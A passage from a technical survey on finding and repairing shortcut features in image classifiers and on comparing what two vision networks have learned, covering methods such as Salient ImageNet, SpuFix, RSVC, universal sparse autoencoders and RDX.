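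The AUC only compares probabilities, so a high value can hide a serious fault. The ConvNeXt-L trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", where the shortcut is handwriting, but it still labelled more than 70 per cent of the handwriting pictures "quill". For "puck", with an AUC of 0.69, it gave every test picture the label, although none showed a puck. Pucks are tiny or invisible in most of the training pictures, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned the object. The share of wrong labels is easier to interpret than the AUC and should appear next to it.

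### Salient ImageNet

In an earlier search, *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined single neurons, also starting from a robust ResNet-50. They ranked the neurons for each class by their average contribution over the pictures assigned to it. They took the top five neurons for each of 232 classes, which they chose largely because classifiers did especially well or badly on them. Five online workers judged whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

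A majority of workers judged that 160 of the 1,160 neurons, spread over 93 classes, responded to a shortcut. This included all five neurons for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". The labels also held beyond the few pictures that the workers had seen. In a second study, workers looked at the 65 training pictures that most activated each shortcut neuron and compared those with the strongest and weakest activations. They found the same feature in both for 152 of the 160 neurons.

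Singla and Feizi tested classifiers by adding noise to the region of the picture that activated a neuron. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4 per cent of drakes. Noise on any of the shortcut regions, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some shortcut lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object.

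Across all the classes, however, noise on shortcuts and noise on objects harmed each of four classifiers about equally. Singla and Feizi take this to mean that the classifiers don't distinguish between shortcuts and objects, but noise might disrupt a network wherever it is. Even the result for drakes shows only that water helps the network recognise a duck that is in the picture. It doesn't show that the network would call an empty pond a "drake", which is what Neuhaus and colleagues mean by a harmful shortcut.

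An extended version of Salient ImageNet lists 630 shortcuts in 357 classes, about twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues found. Its criteria were looser, since a majority vote was enough and a generated image didn't have to show the shortcut. Even so, it lists no shortcut for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car".

One reason is that the top neurons are often redundant. Three of the five neurons for "badger" responded most strongly to the same five pictures. Four of the neurons for "groom" responded to very similar scenes, yet the workers labelled three as shortcuts and one as part of the object. When Neuhaus and colleagues ran their own method on Singla and Feizi's network, it found separate components for the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees.

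The figure of 46 favours the newer method, because the 100 classes came from its own discoveries. The two methods also tend to find different things, so it makes sense to use both. PCA is more likely to find a feeder that appears in 15 per cent of the pictures, because its contribution varies a lot, even though it is small on average. Ranking neurons by their average contribution is more likely to find a background that appears in every picture, which has a large average contribution but hardly varies.

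### Shortcuts that researchers planted

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in ImageNet, so researchers can't tell how many these searches miss. They can test for misses by planting a shortcut themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with pictures of dog breeds. They tied a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class in the training data. They then added the shortcut to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85 per cent switched to the chosen class, they counted the network as relying on the shortcut. In the clean comparison networks, fewer than 10 per cent switched.

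TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it had trouble detecting the blur. When the researchers scored only ordinary medical concepts, as someone who didn't suspect a shortcut would, the scores for the shortcut networks did not differ significantly from those for the clean ones. TCAV at least raised no false alarms, whereas heatmaps often highlighted the tag even in networks that didn't use it.

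Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
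|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty classifier. Without a warning, no explanation was enough.

This is strong evidence against relying on TCAV to reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects. That is unsurprising, because TCAV only scores concepts that a user supplies. It is weaker evidence against methods that extract directions from the training pictures, which Adebayo and colleagues didn't test. Those pictures contain the shortcut, so a method like Neuhaus and colleagues' can show people a feeder they never asked about. People could still miss the blur, because they have to notice what the pictures have in common. Singla and Feizi acknowledge a similar limit for properties such as gender or race, which heatmaps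 can't highlight.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then used a second classifier to predict, from a single explanation, which kind of network had produced it. On simple shapes, the classifier was right 71 to 74 per cent of the time with concept explanations, 72 to 83 per cent with heatmaps and 80 to 89 per cent with influential training pictures. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

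So the explanations contain traces of the shortcut, though Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't see them. But their classifier had learned from the explanations of 140 other networks, half of them with the same shortcut, and someone auditing a single network has no such set for comparison. *Hide and Seek* (2026) also compared networks, planting a shortcut at 11 different rates. The concept scores tracked the networks' growing reliance on it, with correlations of 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. Without the rest of the series, one network's low scores for the expected concepts would be hard to interpret.

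Recent attempts to discover shortcuts without a prior suspicion have had mixed results. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five false cues in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method described three clearly and the fourth only vaguely (as a "continuous sound" instead of wind), and it raised no false alarms. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) removes the human inspector by looking for concepts that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it. Its examples are "freight car" and "hummingbird", two of the classes that Neuhaus and colleagues had already identified, but two examples are too few to establish how often the method works.

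*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) has the least encouraging results. Delzer and Bender used nine versions of five small datasets, and had planted or strengthened a shortcut in most of the versions. In one, a watermark was usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. The network trained on that version classified 94 per cent of its validation pictures correctly, but its accuracy was only 51 per cent when every combination of smile and watermark had equal weight.

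The researchers looked for the shortcuts with SpRAy, which groups images whose heatmaps, or comparable scores from deeper layers, are similar. It gave no usable result for four of the nine versions, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for and tried many settings. Sometimes it found a shortcut that nobody had planned. It grouped tissue samples by a black bar across a few of the images instead of by the colour of the stain, and faces by background colour instead of gender. The task was hard because the rarest groups had only about ten images, but real medical datasets can be just as small.

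*Probing the Probes* (2025) confirms that even an accurate CAV can rely heavily on correlated features, so a test can mislead even when researchers suspect the right shortcut. For example, a CAV for "hospital tag" might detect the dark border around the tag instead. Adding the tag itself to new X-rays avoids this mistake.

### Repairing the classifier

Once people have identified a harmful component, they can remove its effect without retraining. The repair by Neuhaus and colleagues, SpuFix, subtracts the component's contribution from the logit whenever it is positive:

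new z_c = z_c − Σ_l max(α_l, 0)

The sum covers only the components marked as shortcuts. To repair a different classifier, SpuFix uses the class's training pictures to find the direction in that classifier's weighted activations that varies most closely with α_l. This requires no new labels.

On the robust network, SpuFix raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. Some of the lost accuracy had been undeserved, because test pictures for classes such as "puck" often don't show the object. In the check with 30 unfiltered pictures, harmful errors fell from 21 to 7. SpuFix brought smaller gains when transferred to other classifiers. The average AUC rose from 0.803 to 0.819 for ConvNeXt-L and from 0.882 to 0.907 for VOLO-D5, a transformer, with almost no change in accuracy.

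SpuFix doesn't remove a shortcut completely. Since α_l measures the difference from the class average, the correction only brings the shortcut down to its average level in the training pictures of the class. That average is low for a feeder that appears in a minority of pictures, but for an ice rink that appears in nearly all pictures of pucks, the correction would leave most of the effect in place.

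Retraining can go further. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) trained ResNet-50s on images with noise added outside the object, and used a penalty based on heatmaps. Accuracy on images with noise in the shortcut regions rose by 11.84 percentage points, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. Delzer and Bender compared five repairs on their nine dataset versions. The averages below weight all versions equally and, within each version, all combinations of class and shortcut equally.

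| Repair | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.7% |
| Retrain the final layer on a balanced set (DFR) | 68.8% |
| Train with more weight on the worst group (Group DRO) | 71.3% |
| Remove the shortcut's CAV from the activations (P-ClArC) | 75.2% |
| Penalise sensitivity to the CAV (RR-ClArC) | 78.9% |
| Add altered pictures that expose the shortcut (CFKD) | 84.1% |

CFKD changes each picture until the classifier switches its label, and a teacher judges whether the object itself has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. Bender helped to develop CFKD. In this experiment the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which a user wouldn't normally have. The other four methods received the true shortcut labels, and most did worse with labels from SpRAy. The test was also unusually hard for retraining the final layer, because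 for most datasets it had only 32 pictures, which the network had usually already learned to classify perfectly.

### When the search finds nothing

These searches can confirm that a classifier uses a shortcut, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it uses none. Neuhaus and colleagues inspected ten of 2,048 components per class. Singla and Feizi inspected five neurons and found more shortcuts among the fourth and fifth than among the higher-ranked ones, so a longer search would probably have found more. Both searches also depend on a person recognising the shortcut in a few pictures.

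How much a negative result is worth depends on how often the search finds shortcuts that exist. Suppose there is an even chance that a class has a harmful shortcut, and the search finds 54 per cent of such shortcuts without false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance that the class has one falls only from 50 to about 32 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.46) / (0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5) ≈ 0.32

The 54 per cent is the share of classes in Spurious ImageNet for which the extended Salient ImageNet also lists a shortcut. It isn't a true detection rate, since the two may list different shortcuts for the same class and nobody knows how many shortcuts both methods missed.

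A hospital could measure the detection rate for its own case by planting a shortcut in a copy of its training data, training a second network on that copy, and giving both networks to inspectors who don't know which is which. If they find the planted shortcut and nothing in the original network, that is some evidence that the original has no similar shortcut. The planted shortcut has to resemble the kind the hospital is worried about, because inspectors who spot a tag in the corner of an X-ray may still miss a slight blur.

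## Comparing two classifiers concept by concept

Comparing a network with a copy that has a planted shortcut is one way to test inspectors. Comparisons also help people choose between two classifiers of similar accuracy, or check whether a new classifier recognises a class by the same features as the one it replaces. Researchers compare how the two networks respond to the same pictures, because directions from two separate concept dictionaries can't always be compared directly. For example, the penultimate layers of a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 have different numbers of units, so the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined.

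### What a single similarity number leaves out

A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It starts from the activations of the same pictures in both networks, X and Y, with one row per picture and the average activation subtracted. The dot products between all pairs of rows form a table of how similar the pictures are to each other in that network. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

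CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used measures of its kind.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, point out that scores like CKA don't identify which features two networks share. Suppose a network records 100 uncorrelated features, all equally strong. A second network that records only four of them has a CKA of 0.2 with the first. A third network that records all 100, but has 100 copies of one of them, also has a CKA of 0.2 with the first, even though the first and third networks' activations can be computed exactly from each other. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push the score towards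 zero, and *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower it.

A high CKA score can also hide an important difference. A network that records 99 of the first network's 100 features has a CKA of 0.995 with it, but the missing feature could be the hospital tag that the first network uses as a shortcut.

### Predicting one network's concepts from the other

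Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, replaced the single number with a score for each concept. Their method, RSVC, proceeds as follows for each class:

1. Collect the pictures that each network assigns to the class. Cut each picture into 16 patches of 64 by 64 pixels, enlarge the patches to the input size and record their activations in the penultimate layer.
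2. Fit ten concepts to each network's activations, with NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for vision transformers.
3. Combine the pictures from both networks. Keep the dictionaries fixed and compute both networks' coefficients for every patch.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the second network's coefficients U₂ from the first network's activations A₁, by choosing the weights W that minimise

   (1/n) ‖A₁W − U₂‖² + λ‖W‖₁

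5. Apply the regression to new pictures and compute the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients of each concept. This is the cross-model concept similarity.
6. Do the same in the other direction. Also let each network predict its own coefficients, which gives the same-model concept similarity.

The term ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Penalizing this sum reduces overfitting and sets many weights to zero, so that each prediction uses only some of the neurons. A regression with this penalty is called a lasso. Each regression learns from 5 to 200 pictures, or 80 to 3,200 patches.

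The same-model similarity is a baseline for how well such a regression can do. A cross-model similarity of 0.6 suggests a real difference if the baseline is 0.95, but not if it is 0.62. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that the baselines were much higher than the cross-model scores, though not perfect. They attribute the imperfect baselines to the dictionary's reconstruction error. But that error alone wouldn't cause this, because ordinary least-squares coefficients are a linear function of the activation however large the error is. The penalty on the weights and the ban on negative coefficients are more likely causes. The ban makes the relationship linear only while the same set of concepts stays active.

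### Why regression works better than matching

A simpler approach would be to pair each concept with the most similar concept in the other network. Kondapaneni and colleagues show how this can fail with an example in which one network has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, while the other has a concept for each. If ears and snouts vary independently and by equal amounts, the combined concept has a correlation of only 0.71 with each separate one. A regression can reproduce the combined concept exactly by adding the two separate ones. Matching also compares only the concepts in the two dictionaries, while the regression uses the first network's full activations, including the residual that its dictionary doesn't capture.

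In the penultimate layers of four pairs of networks, the best match usually gave a lower similarity than the regression did. But matching takes little compute, so it was used to compare many layers at once. Similarity was highest in the early layers, fell with depth and rose slightly near the end. Matching may have caused part of the fall, because it underestimates similarity whenever one network merges features that the other keeps separate.

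The drawback of regression is that it can find a concept in a network that has no single concept like it. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) proves that one set of concepts can be perfectly predictable from another even when every correlation between individual concepts is arbitrarily small. For example, a concept that is the sum of 100 independent, equally strong features has a correlation of only 0.1 with each of them. A high cross-model similarity therefore means that the other network's activations encode the information linearly, but not that the network represents it as one concept or that its final layer uses it.

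### The barbell example

To see how a predicted concept with low similarity differs from the actual one, a person has to look at image patches, and those with the largest coefficients are not enough. The regression minimises squared error, which favours accuracy on the largest coefficients, so the two concepts may share their top patches but differ on all the others. RSVC therefore displays three groups of patches: those with the largest actual coefficients, those where the prediction is furthest below the actual value, and those where it is furthest above.

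Kondapaneni and colleagues applied this method to a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S), both trained on ImageNet. One of the ResNet's concepts for the class "barbell" responded mainly to hands and arms lifting a barbell. Their predictions of this concept from the transformer's activations were too low for pictures of people around gym equipment and too high for pictures that focused on weight plates. They concluded that the transformer has no feature for hands lifting weights. When they gave ChatGPT-4o the top pictures and the over-predicted ones, it similarly described the first group as people exercising and the second as mostly equipment.

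The transformer may still have separate features for hands and for barbells. Suppose the ResNet's concept is 1 when a picture contains both and 0 otherwise, and that all four combinations of hands and barbells are equally common. The best linear prediction from perfect detectors of hands and barbells is then 0.75 for pictures with both and 0.25 for pictures with only one. This is too low for people lifting weights and too high for equipment alone, which is roughly the observed pattern. The correlation between the prediction and the concept would still be 0.82, so the score isn't necessarily very low when the transformer lacks a feature for the combination.

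Other differences were also easy to describe. ViT-S had a concept for mixed fruit including strawberries, which the ResNet-50 could not reproduce. Of DINO and MAE, two transformers that learned from unlabelled pictures before training on birds, only DINO isolated the tail of blue jays. For a volleyball concept that a ResNet-18 predicted poorly, the regression relied on neurons that responded to nets, balls in the air and players in indoor gyms, apparently combining these related features to approximate players in action.

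Kondapaneni and colleagues selected examples that people could interpret, so these may be clearer than most. They also caution that a network that lacks a concept isn't necessarily less accurate, since it can recognise a barbell in many ways.

### A planted difference

One test of RSVC compared two ResNet-18s that differed in a known way. Both were trained from scratch on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, with a pink square of 20 by 20 pixels added at random places in some of the pictures. For the first network, the square appeared on 70 per cent of the pictures of the Common Eider, a sea duck, so it helped to predict that class. For the second, it appeared on half the pictures of every class, so it did not help to predict any of them. Every eider in the test pictures had a square, but RSVC works with patches, and only some of these contained the square, so it could be told apart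 from the duck.

One of the first network's eider concepts clearly responded to the pink square. The second network's activations could not predict that concept, and the similarity was about 0. The similarity was very high for two other eider concepts: the bird's black and white plumage and the water behind it.

This is good evidence that RSVC can isolate a difference without marking everything else as different. But the test was easy, because few things in bird photographs look like a pink square and training had pushed the second network to discard it. If that network had kept the square in its activations and ignored it only in the final layer, RSVC would have given a high similarity even though only one classifier used the square. Computing v_k·w_c for the square in both networks would reveal this difference.

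RSVC can also miss differences that lie in the residual, because it predicts only the ten concepts in each dictionary. When the researchers increased the dictionary size from 10 to 20 concepts, the number of dissimilar concepts grew disproportionately. A heavier penalty on the weights also lowered the similarity scores. A statement such as "a fifth of the concepts differ" therefore depends on the settings as well as on the networks. The researchers add that the reconstruction error varies between networks, which may explain some of the patterns in the scores.

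### One dictionary for several networks

RSVC fits a dictionary to each network, then translates between the dictionaries. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) instead gives all the networks a shared list of concepts from the start. Each network has its own encoder and its own directions, but coefficient k is meant to stand for the same concept in every network.

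At each training step, the method picks one network i at random and encodes a batch of its activations into coefficients Z_i. It then tries to rebuild the activations of every network j from those coefficients, using that network's directions V_j, and adds up the errors:

Σ_j ‖A_j − Z_i V_j‖

Finally, it adjusts network i's encoder and directions to reduce the total. Coefficients from one network must therefore describe an image patch well enough to reconstruct the other networks' activations for that patch.

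Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 concepts on three transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match pictures with captions) and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet. They used the last layer's vectors for individual patches and left out class tokens because SigLIP doesn't have one. The ViT computes its logits from its class token, so the dictionary doesn't split them into contributions from each concept.

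The table gives the share of variance in each network's activations that the dictionaries explained. The dictionaries were trained only on ImageNet, and the last two columns give the shared dictionary's results on textures and celebrity faces.

| Network | Separate dictionary | Shared dictionary | Shared, textures | Shared, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | about 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
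| SigLIP | about 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| ViT | about 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Sharing the dictionary reduced the explained variance slightly for DINOv2 and more for the other two networks. The explained variance was also positive when the coefficients came from one network and the activations from another. This shows that the networks share some features, but a positive value only means that the reconstruction was better than always predicting the average activation, which would score zero.

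To measure how widely the networks share a concept, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often it was active in each one. With p_i for network i's share of those occasions and M for the number of networks, they computed

entropy = −(1/log M) Σ_i p_i log p_i

The entropy is 1 when a concept is active equally often in every network and 0 when it is active in only one. More than 1,000 concepts had an entropy at or near 1. A second group had an entropy around 0.6, close to the value of 0.63 for a concept that is active equally often in two networks and never in the third.

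A concept can be active equally often in all three networks but on different patches. When a concept was active on a patch in DINOv2, it was also active there in both other networks only 27 per cent of the time. The figure was 34 per cent for SigLIP and 33 per cent for the ViT. For about 100 concepts, activity coincided in all three networks between 50 and 80 per cent of the time.

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with sparse autoencoders trained on each network separately, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. The matches covered 38 per cent of the concepts for the ViT, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 23 per cent for SigLIP, compared with none for random directions. They infer that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss.

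That conclusion needs another baseline. Retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same network also changes many of its directions, so some of the unmatched concepts may only reflect this instability. Comparing two autoencoders trained separately on one network with the same settings would show how many.

### What a shared dictionary hides

A few concepts were active almost exclusively in one network. DINOv2's included lines that converge on a vanishing point, tilted scenes and the corners of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues connect these to DINOv2's training, which rewards consistency between different views of a picture. One of SigLIP's concepts responded to both star shapes and the word "star", as one might expect from a network that learned from captions.

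The networks may have many more model-specific concepts than the dictionary contains, because its training rewards shared ones more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) finds that the training objective of crosscoders, a similar kind of joint dictionary, inherently favours shared features in language models. Here, each network's coefficients are used to rebuild all three networks, which gives nine combinations. A concept that all three share can reduce the error in all nine, while one that exists only in DINOv2 can reduce it in just one.

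A shared dictionary can also make two different concepts look like one. Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish translation, which converts one network's activations into another's, from concept consistency, which means that each coefficient stands for the same thing in both networks. They scored several methods on the same kinds of network, where higher scores are better.

| Method | Translation | Concept consistency |
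|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Crosscoder, coefficients summed over networks | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each network encoded alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Coupled sparse autoencoder | 0.732 | 0.795 |

The universal autoencoder translates well, but its coefficients correspond less closely. The coupled autoencoder, the paper's own method, adds a penalty when two networks give different coefficients to the same picture. It needs matching activations for only 1 in 100 training examples.

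The two crosscoder rows show how a method can create agreement by design. A crosscoder adds up the coefficients from all the networks, so each network appears to have the same concepts. The agreement vanished when Dhimoila and colleagues encoded each network separately. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi and Rivaz, 2025) uses a related method that forces the same coefficients to be active in every network, so finding the same concepts active there is also no evidence that the networks would agree without this rule.

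The alignment scores agree with people's judgments of which concepts match. Dhimoila and colleagues showed participants the top pictures for a concept in one network, then asked which of two groups of pictures showed the matching concept in another network. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for well-aligned concepts as for concepts from autoencoders trained without alignment.

### Grouping the pictures on which networks disagree

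Two networks can have nearly the same concepts and still differ in accuracy. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) showed this in *Representational Difference Explanations* with a small network that distinguishes handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. They compared the network at two points in training, first at 94 per cent accuracy and then at 98 per cent. They used NMF to extract three concepts from each version and displayed the strongest examples of each concept. The two sets of images looked almost identical.

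The two versions differed in their weaker coefficients. Both had a concept whose top pictures were all 5s, but in the less accurate version that concept responded more strongly to some 3s and 8s than it did in the other. Those pictures never reached the top of the ranking, so nobody looking at the concept would have seen them. K-means also gave matching pictures for the two versions. A sparse autoencoder did worse, because its pictures made the less accurate version look better at separating the digits.

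Their alternative, RDX, looks directly for pictures that only one network places close together. It compares networks A and B in four steps:

1. For each picture i, rank all the other pictures by their distance from it, separately in each network. Let a_ij and b_ij be the ranks of picture j in A and B.
2. Compute the difference for every pair:

   G_ij = tanh(γ (a_ij − b_ij) / min(a_ij, b_ij))

3. Convert each difference into an affinity, exp(−βG_ij), and average the affinities of i to j and j to i.
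4. Divide the pictures into groups with high affinities inside each group, using a method called spectral clustering. Discard the group with the lowest average affinity, and display a small set of pictures from each of the others.

Using ranks makes distances comparable between networks with different scales. Dividing by the smaller rank in step 2 gives more weight to close neighbours. Suppose γ is 0.1 and β is 5, both values they used. If picture j is the nearest neighbour of i in A but only the 101st in B, the difference is almost exactly −1 and the affinity is 148. If the ranks are instead 500 and 600, still 100 apart, the difference is −0.02 and the affinity is 1.1.

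For the digits, RDX found groups of unusually written 3s, 5s and 8s that the 94 per cent version placed together and the 98 per cent version kept apart. It also found difficult 3s and difficult 5s that only the more accurate version grouped by digit, but no such group of 8s. This fits a separate check, in which classifiers trained on the two versions' activations agreed on 98 per cent of the 8s but only 95 per cent of the 3s and 5s.

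### How well RDX recovers known differences

Kondapaneni and colleagues then created pairs of networks with known differences. In one pair, both networks learned from normal and upside-down digits, but only the second had separate labels for the upside-down ones. RDX showed that the first network mixed normal and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s. In another test, they removed "spotted wing" from the 112 concept scores of a concept bottleneck model for birds. The groups for the full version contained mainly birds with spotted wings, while those for the reduced version mixed birds with and without them. NMF and K-means mostly produced pictures unrelated to the differences.

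They also defined a success rate, the share of pairs within the displayed groups that are closer together in the intended network than in the other. RDX had higher success rates than NMF, K-means, PCA and sparse autoencoders in all the experiments. When they compared a network trained to label 5s as 3s with an ordinary one, RDX's rates were between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on the direction of the comparison and on which of two versions of RDX they used.

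The comparison favours RDX, because the success rate measures almost exactly what RDX looks for, while the other methods examine one network at a time. Kondapaneni and colleagues didn't test RSVC or universal autoencoders, which are designed for comparing networks. The success rate also doesn't show whether the groups are informative. The two versions of RDX had similar rates on the pair with 3s and 5s, but in one direction, one version gave three groups that all showed the planted difference, while the other gave one group that showed it and two unrelated groups. They therefore advise against relying on the rate without looking at the pictures.

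### Differences that may not affect the label

RDX can pick up differences that a linear layer could easily undo, such as one network giving more weight to colour. To remove these differences, the researchers often start by applying the linear transformation that makes one network's activations as similar as possible to the other's, as measured by CKA. When they compared CLIP with a version trained further on photographs of nature, RDX no longer picked out a group of maples in autumn colours after this step. Both networks could represent the group, but it was less prominent in one of them.

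Even the remaining differences may have little to do with classification. The further training raised accuracy on four species of maple from 75.2 to 79.6 per cent. RDX found two groups of autumn leaves, one of red maples and one of silver maples, that only the further-trained network kept distinct, but classifiers trained on either network's activations did reasonably well on both. A third group, mostly silver maples near rocks and water, seemed more relevant to classification. The further-trained network got eight of its nine pictures right, and the original CLIP got four.

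RDX is only weakly linked to the label because it does not use the class weights. Its distances include directions that the final layer ignores, and a feature that varies little barely affects them, even if it decides the class. RDX also returns groups of pictures instead of directions, so there is no v_k from which to compute a contribution. One could compute a pattern CAV from the pictures in a group and multiply it by w_c.

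Kondapaneni and colleagues also note that RDX would split a gradual property such as roundness into several concepts, because it doesn't fit into a group of nine pictures, and that the method has to store a distance for every pair of pictures. They used it on sets of up to about 5,000. At that size it is quick, taking 33 seconds on 5,000 bird pictures, and it requires no training. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) has since reused RDX's ranks and difference function to train one network to imitate another, concentrating on the pictures where the two disagree.

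### Differences that are hard to name

All these methods require someone to recognise what a set of pictures has in common, and this may be hardest for the concepts that distinguish one network from another. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined the penultimate layers of 162 networks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each network, they computed the similarities between 22,248 pictures of objects and decomposed those similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions. They then matched the dimensions one to one between every pair of networks and scored how consistently each dimension reappeared.

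Online raters looked at the 64 strongest pictures for 1,059 of these dimensions. They found no interpretable pattern in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared. Some of the least shared dimensions may be artefacts of the factorization, since repeated runs on one network didn't agree perfectly. Others may be features that one network merges and another splits, which one-to-one matching would score as different. Others may have a pattern that shows only in weaker examples, which the raters didn't see, as happened with the handwritten digits. But if even part of the result reflects the networks themselves, clear examples such as the barbell and the blue jay's tail are not typical of the differences between two classifiers.

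## Whether the concepts that matter most are the ones classifiers share

If only one of two classifiers has a concept, the difference matters in practice mainly when that concept affects labels. Researchers have therefore asked whether networks tend to share the concepts they rely on most. Their answers differ, partly because they define importance and sharing differently. In some studies a concept is important if it adds to a class score, and in others if it helps to reconstruct the activation. A concept can count as shared if it can be predicted from the other network, if it is active on the same image patches in both, or if it ranks images similarly in both.

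### Similarity and importance in four pairs of networks

Kondapaneni and colleagues plotted the cross-model similarity of each RSVC concept against its importance. They compared a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50, the ResNet-50 with the small transformer ViT-S, and ViT-S with the larger ViT-L, all trained on ImageNet. They also compared DINO with MAE, both fine-tuned on bird photographs. They measured importance using integrated gradients from a zero baseline. For a logit in this layer, this measure equals the concept's average contribution.

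Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. The ResNets also had a long tail of concepts that were dissimilar and unimportant. In every pair of networks except DINO and MAE, a few concepts, such as the ResNet-50's concept for hands lifting a barbell, had low or medium similarity but medium or high importance. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between two networks comes from many concepts of medium similarity and medium importance acting together, and that some networks also learn unique concepts that matter a great deal.

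A similarity of 0.6 still leaves a large prediction error. In an ordinary least-squares fit with correlation r, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the concept's standard deviation. That is 80 per cent of the standard deviation at r = 0.6 and 44 per cent at r = 0.9. Two networks can therefore share most of their concepts by this standard and still disagree considerably about how strongly each one is present in a given patch.

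The two axes of the plots also measure different properties of a concept's coefficient. Importance from a zero baseline depends on the coefficient's average, while correlation depends only on how it varies. Suppose the coefficient of "four-legged body" is between 4.8 and 5.2 in every zebra patch, and each unit adds 0.5 to the logit. The concept's average contribution is about 2.5, which may be the largest of any concept. But the correlation depends only on variations of up to 0.2 around the average, which change the logit by at most 0.1. If another network can't predict those variations, the concept will look both important and unique, even though both networks may detect a body in every patch.

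### Swapping in the other network's coefficients

The replacement test checks whether a low similarity has any effect on the output. To compare networks A and B, Kondapaneni and colleagues took one of A's concepts at a time and proceeded as follows:

1. Predict the concept's coefficients from B's activations, using the regression from RSVC.
2. Put these predictions in place of A's real coefficients, and leave A's other concepts unchanged.
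3. Rebuild A's activations from the altered coefficients and pass them through A's final layer.
4. Do the same with coefficients predicted from A's own activations, and compare the two results.

Step 4 matters because even A's own regression makes errors. Comparing the two predictions keeps those errors from counting as differences between the networks. The researchers recorded the distance between the two sets of rebuilt activations, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs, and how often the predicted labels agreed. They plotted each measure against the drop in correlation from A's own prediction to B's.

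The rebuilt activations moved further apart as similarity fell, whatever the concept's importance. The outputs also diverged more as similarity fell when the concept was important, but their divergence hardly changed when it was unimportant. Whether the label changed depended on both similarity and importance.

Some of this follows from the arithmetic of the final layer. If B's prediction differs from A's by e, the logit of class c changes by e(v_k·w_c), where v_k·w_c is the concept's slope. An error of 0.5 changes the logit by 1 if the slope is 2, but by only 0.05 if the slope is 0.1, so even a badly predicted concept can't affect that logit much if its slope is shallow.

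The divergence depends on all the classes, but the importance score covers only one. A concept could have no effect on the "zebra" logit and a large effect on "horse", so replacing it could still change the probabilities. The test showed little sign of this among the unimportant concepts, a result that their low importance scores did not guarantee. The test also identifies false alarms like the four-legged body, because replacing its coefficients would barely change the output.

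The test uses only A's final layer, so it estimates how A would behave if it had to rely on B's information about a concept, but not whether B uses that information. It also leaves A's residual out of both versions, so differences in the residual don't affect the result.

DINO and MAE were more similar than the other pairs, but small drops in similarity changed their outputs about as much as larger drops did for the other pairs. Kondapaneni and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was the bird dataset or how the networks were pretrained. Bird species often differ only in small details, so the margins between their logits may be narrow and easy to reverse.

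### Other explanations for the pattern
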